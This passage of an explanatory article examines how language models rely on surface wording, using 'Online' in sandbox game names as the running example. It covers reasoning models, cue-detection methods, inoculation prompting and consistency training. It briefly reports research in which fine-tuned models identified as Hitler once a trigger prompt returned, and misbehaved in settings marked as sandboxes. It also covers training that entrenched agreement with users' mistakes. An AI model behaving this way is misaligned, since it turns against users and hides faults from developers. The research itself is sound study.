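These scores show that the probability of the wording can affect GPT-4's performance on a task with one right answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the scores don't measure how often this happens today.

### Does reasoning step by step remove the problem?

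OpenAI's o1 was an early test of this, because OpenAI had trained it to work through problems in hidden intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the same tasks. On the cipher test, it got 92 per cent of the most probable sentences right and 47 per cent of the least probable. It scored far higher than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was wider, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

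On rare versions of common tasks, o1 came much closer to overcoming the problem. It scored 99.9 per cent when it had to make a word from the second letters of other words, and 100 per cent on ordinary acronyms, which use the first letters. But it used far more tokens on the rare version, which suggests that this version was harder for it.

The researchers suspected that some scores were too close to perfect to show the full effect, so they made two tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded rot-13 and the rarer rot-12 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 when the answer was less probable.

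If reasoning lets a model do a task almost perfectly, likely wording will rarely cause errors, even if the model still prefers it. In the invented example, if careful decoding raised the odds for "otters" from 9 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, the model would get the word right about 99 per cent of the time, although "others" was still 100 times as probable in the sentence. For a user, that is as good as removing the preference, but the model would still choose a wrong word that was a million times as probable as the right one. This fits o1's results, in which errors returned when the task was harder or the answer stranger.

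Reasoning steps are also text that a model generates. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 could drift towards likely wording in its hidden reasoning, and could also choose, from several lines of reasoning, the one with the more plausible result. They propose having models run code for such tasks. A short program decodes rot-13 the same way whether or not the answer sounds plausible, so the problem can probably be removed for ciphers, provided that the model uses the program.

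The experiments on concepts also suggest that reasoning reduces the problem. DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two make a fairly good comparison. On examples from game theory, where a model can check a definition against the numbers, R1 misclassified 9 per cent and V3 about 24 per cent. On psychological biases, R1 did slightly worse than V3, though the difference was within the margin of error. R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples and worse at editing them. Reasoning seems to have helped most where a model can turn a definition into a series of checks.

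Lepori and colleagues gave their hidden-grid task to leading commercial reasoning models as well as open models. The reasoning models could sometimes use the layout they had inferred, but not reliably. This limitation was therefore still present in February 2026, more than a year after o1's release. But the task tests whether models can use new information in a prompt, so the result is little evidence about whether likely wording still distorts answers in models of that generation. The scores of o1-preview can't settle that either, because it came out in September 2024.

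Reasoning would help with the ten game names only if the model checked, in its intermediate steps, whether "Online" suited the game. A model more or less has to work through the letters of a cipher, because a guess will usually be wrong, but it can list names without checking them because the first ones it produces will usually look acceptable.

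## How can reliance on surface words be detected and reduced?

A list of names can't show why a chatbot keeps using "Online", but comparing its answers to different requests can help. A simple test would ask for:

- one name for a sandbox game
- a list of 20 names for sandbox games
- one name for an offline, single-player sandbox game
- one name for "a game where players experiment freely and set their own goals", without the word "sandbox"
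- one name for an online role-playing game

A researcher would send each request many times, starting a new conversation each time. The table shows how often "Online" should appear under each rival explanation. These are predictions, because no published study appears to have run this test.

| Explanation | One name | List of 20 | Offline game | No "sandbox" | Online role-playing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
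| The model confuses sandbox games with online role-playing games | Often | Equally often | Rarely | Rarely | As often as for sandbox games |
| The word "sandbox" makes "Online" more likely | Often | Equally often | Often | Rarely | No clear prediction |
| The model copies earlier names | Sometimes | In most names of some lists and few of others | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The model settles on the likeliest ending | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always or hardly ever | Nearly always or hardly ever | Nearly always or hardly ever |
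| The request was ambiguous | Often | Equally often | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

The offline request is the most informative because it distinguishes a model that responds only to the word "sandbox" from one that has mistaken the kind of game. If "Online" appears just as often when the request omits "sandbox", the model may use "Online" for games of every kind.

Confusion and ambiguity predict nearly the same results, so the test needs a follow-up question to distinguish them, such as whether *Minecraft* is a sandbox game. The answer should be no if the model is confused, and yes if it had only guessed at the user's meaning. Verbalized Sampling, which prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities, would help test the fourth explanation. If the model was just producing the most likely ending, this method should make "Online" less frequent.

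Using a word in a prompt can make it more likely to appear in the answer, so some of the requests should avoid "online" and "offline" and instead describe a shared world or the lack of a network connection.

### How many names the test needs

If the true rate is p and the test collects n independent names, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a rate of 30 per cent and 200 names, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. This sample is large enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 2 per cent, but not from 25 per cent, because the difference between two such samples has a margin of error of about 9 points.

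The formula doesn't work for ten lists of 20 names, although they also contain 200 names. If the model copies, the second name in a list partly repeats what the first has already shown. When ρ is the correlation between two names in the same list and m is the length of the list, 200 names are worth only

200 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the urn example with a starting weight of 1, ρ is 0.5, so the ten lists are worth about 19 independent names and the margin grows to about 21 points. It would take 105 lists to match 200 separate conversations.

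Lists are still useful for detecting copying. If each name independently had a 30 per cent chance of containing "Online", fewer than one list in a thousand would lack the word. In the urn example, 31 per cent of lists lack it. The first name in each list can't be a copy of an earlier one, so "Online" should appear there about as often as it does in single names.

### Searching for unknown cues

This test is possible only because someone has already noticed "Online" and suspects "sandbox". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates the search for cues that text classifiers rely on.

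A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that can check any text, for example to see whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". The software discards duplicates and faulty code, then keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate samples. For MultiNLI, the sentence pairs described earlier, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

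A classifier may not use a pattern that appears in the data. This can be tested by having GPT-4o edit examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and having a second model check the edits. If the classifier relies on the pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough initial training, relied on six. Removing shared words lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

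Neither model met the test's criterion for relying on the pattern most strongly linked to a label, which is "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. The edits still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, and the pattern occurs in only about 1 per cent of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases to confirm a real effect.

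The results for film reviews are more convincing. The search found groups of words such as "excellent" and "superb" that went with positive reviews, and others that went with negative ones. BERT relied on none of the 13 groups that the researchers could test. The correlation between "excellent" and positive reviews doesn't need fixing, because the word expresses a positive opinion. An edit that keeps the opinion presumably has to replace it with another favourable word.

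In a human audit, 94 of 100 edits kept the right answer. But the method can find only patterns that code can check, so it misses cues such as topic and style. An edit may also change other things about the text. When several patterns occur together, the software removes them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them.

UNMASK tests classifiers, but one could adapt it to models that invent names by measuring the probability of "Online" instead of the probability of a label. Replacing "sandbox" with a definition, as in the fourth request above, is already an edit of this kind.

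### Training on counterexamples

Once developers know which cue the model relies on, they can train it on examples where following that cue gives the wrong answer. This worked for BERT on the HANS sentence pairs, although BERT learned a new shortcut about passives because of a gap in the added examples.

Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to balance existing data instead of writing new examples. They sorted comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, by label and by whether each pattern was present. They took equal numbers from each group, so that a word such as "Muslim" no longer predicted toxicity. Retraining only BERT's final layer on this data raised its lowest accuracy on any group from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, but reduced its average accuracy from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent.

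The same procedure didn't help with MultiNLI. The best method there trained BERT alongside a small model that was given only the cues, so that learning the cues did less to reduce BERT's training error. It also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. This raised BERT's score on HANS, where guessing would score 50 per cent, from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent. BERT therefore still relied on shared words much of the time.

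For game names, developers could add texts about offline sandbox games whose titles lack "Online", though nobody appears to have tried this. In the invented collection of 1,000 mentions, using the ten explicit statements that a game was offline hardly lowered the average loss. With 190 more such mentions, using them would lower the loss by about 0.04, so training would favor learning the exception much more strongly. The collection should also keep online sandbox games with "Online" in their titles, or the model might learn never to use the word.

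### Naming the unwanted rule during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper by Daniel Tan and colleagues, gives an example in which all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when used without that instruction.

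In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper from the same month, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

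The researchers compared six inoculation prompts, including "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", with at least ten training runs for each. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. The method also worked when food was the misleading concept and the prompt no longer listed the topics of each review.

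*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away. If the instruction already makes an answer likely, training has less reason to build the same tendency into the model. Wichers and colleagues express the idea as

change in the behaviour = k × (rate in the training answers − rate with the instruction before training)

The change is for prompts without the instruction, and k measures how well training carries over to them. In a small experiment with other traits, k was close to 1.

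Suppose, hypothetically, that a model uses "Online" in 30 per cent of names and is trained on answers that use it in 72 per cent. Ordinary training would raise the model's rate to about 72 per cent. If the training prompts include an instruction to use "Online" that already produces a rate of 70 per cent, the formula predicts that the rate without the instruction will rise by only 2 points, to 32 per cent. This fits the ambiance experiment, in which the prompts that made the untrained model rely most on ambiance also tended to be the best inoculation prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

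### Limits of inoculation

Developers must know the unwanted rule to name it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find and remove spurious correlations without naming them first. Wichers and colleagues also tested inoculation only during fine-tuning, so their results don't show that it can remove a link between "sandbox" and "Online" that a model has already learned from web text.

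Some of the benefit may come from using a fixed prompt at all, rather than from naming the rule. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so the model shows less of it when the prompt is absent. This can suppress wanted behaviour too. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole ambiance result, since fixed prompts about food and shoe size worked much less well.

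The unwanted behaviour can also return. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training made some models identify as Hitler. Using one inoculation prompt during training eliminated this when the models had no system prompt (a developer's standing instruction). With the inoculation prompt restored, they identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when the model's internal representation of them resembles that of the training prompt. When a prompt told it to rely on ambiance, the ambiance model likewise did so more than an ordinary model did.

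An inoculation prompt can itself become a surface cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put an invented token in the prompts to mark the setting where bad behaviour was expected. The trained models often behaved badly even when the prompt negated the statement containing the token. Ordinary words with similar meanings also had an effect. A prompt containing the word "sandbox", meaning an isolated computer environment, raised the rate of bad behaviour from 0.21 to 0.38.

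### Rewarding agreement

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. It doesn't need correct answers because it uses the model's own output as the target. But if the model's usual answer follows a shortcut, training can make the shortcut more common.

One version has the model write three answers, keeps the one to which it gives the highest average probability per token, and trains the model on that answer. Suppose that 30 per cent of the names the model writes contain "Online" and, as an extreme case, that these always score higher than the others. The chance that at least one of three names contains the word is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, so 66 per cent of the names in the new training data will contain it. If the model learns that rate and the developers repeat the process, the rate rises to 96 per cent. If names with "Online"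 always scored lowest instead, the first round would cut the rate to 3 per cent.

Africa and Mani prove a general form of this result in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (June 2026). Choosing the highest-scoring answer can't make a fault less common if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to have it as lower-scoring ones. They then tested seven kinds of consistency training on models with deliberately induced faults, including the ambiance shortcut.

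Consistency training didn't generally strengthen the shortcut in the 173 runs, and half of them reduced it. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the average change across the five methods that train on a model's own answers was only −0.3 points. In ten exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reliance on ambiance fell by an average of 25.5 points.

By contrast, only a quarter of 174 runs reduced agreement with users' mistakes, and some of the increase seems to have come from the way the methods selected answers. Training on agreement can therefore strengthen a fault, but whether it would do so for "Online" is unknown. The risk is greatest if "Online" is the most likely ending, because names that contain it would then tend to score well.

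Another kind of consistency training uses pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without, and trains the model to answer both the way it answers the prompt without the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies this to inoculated models, using the inoculation prompt as the cue. For game names, the pair could be a request that says "sandbox" and one that gives the definition instead. This would help only if the model gave good names when given the definition. In Africa and Mani's experiment, a version of this training lowered reliance on ambiance by 13.2 points on average and a related method raised it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically reliable.

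### What users can try

Most chatbot users can't retrain the model, so they have to change the prompt. Wichers and colleagues tested this on the model that had learned the ambiance shortcut, telling it that reviews could have any rating "regardless of category". The instruction made only a small difference. A rule learned through fine-tuning may be harder to override than a loose association with "Online", but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a general warning.

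A more specific prompt would state the game's defining features and what they mean for its title. It would state that players experiment freely and set their own goals, that the game has no network connection, and that its name should not suggest one. This has not been tested on game names, although a reminder did help a small model apply information it already had about people's beliefs.

Another untested approach is to ask for names that suit an atypical sandbox game, such as one about redesigning sewers. This might steer the model away from online role-playing games, or the model might just add "Online" to words about sewers.

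A third untested suggestion is to have the model check each name against the definition. Step-by-step reasoning helps most when a model can turn a definition into specific checks, so "Does this title imply a feature the game lacks?" is probably a better question than "Is this a good name?" Wang and colleagues found that strong associations can make models confident when they are wrong, so the model's confidence in its answer is not a reliable guide.

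A ban on the word "Online" is easier to enforce, but it doesn't give the model the concept. A substitute such as "Multiplayer" would be just as wrong for an offline game. A similar problem occurs in training. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim, which requires giving the right answer as well as agreeing less.

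The ban would also remove a useful word from the names of games that really are online. Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar drawback in detecting toxic comments. When one training method used their patterns instead of single words, BERT became more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups of people tested, but it missed more of the toxic comments about each group.
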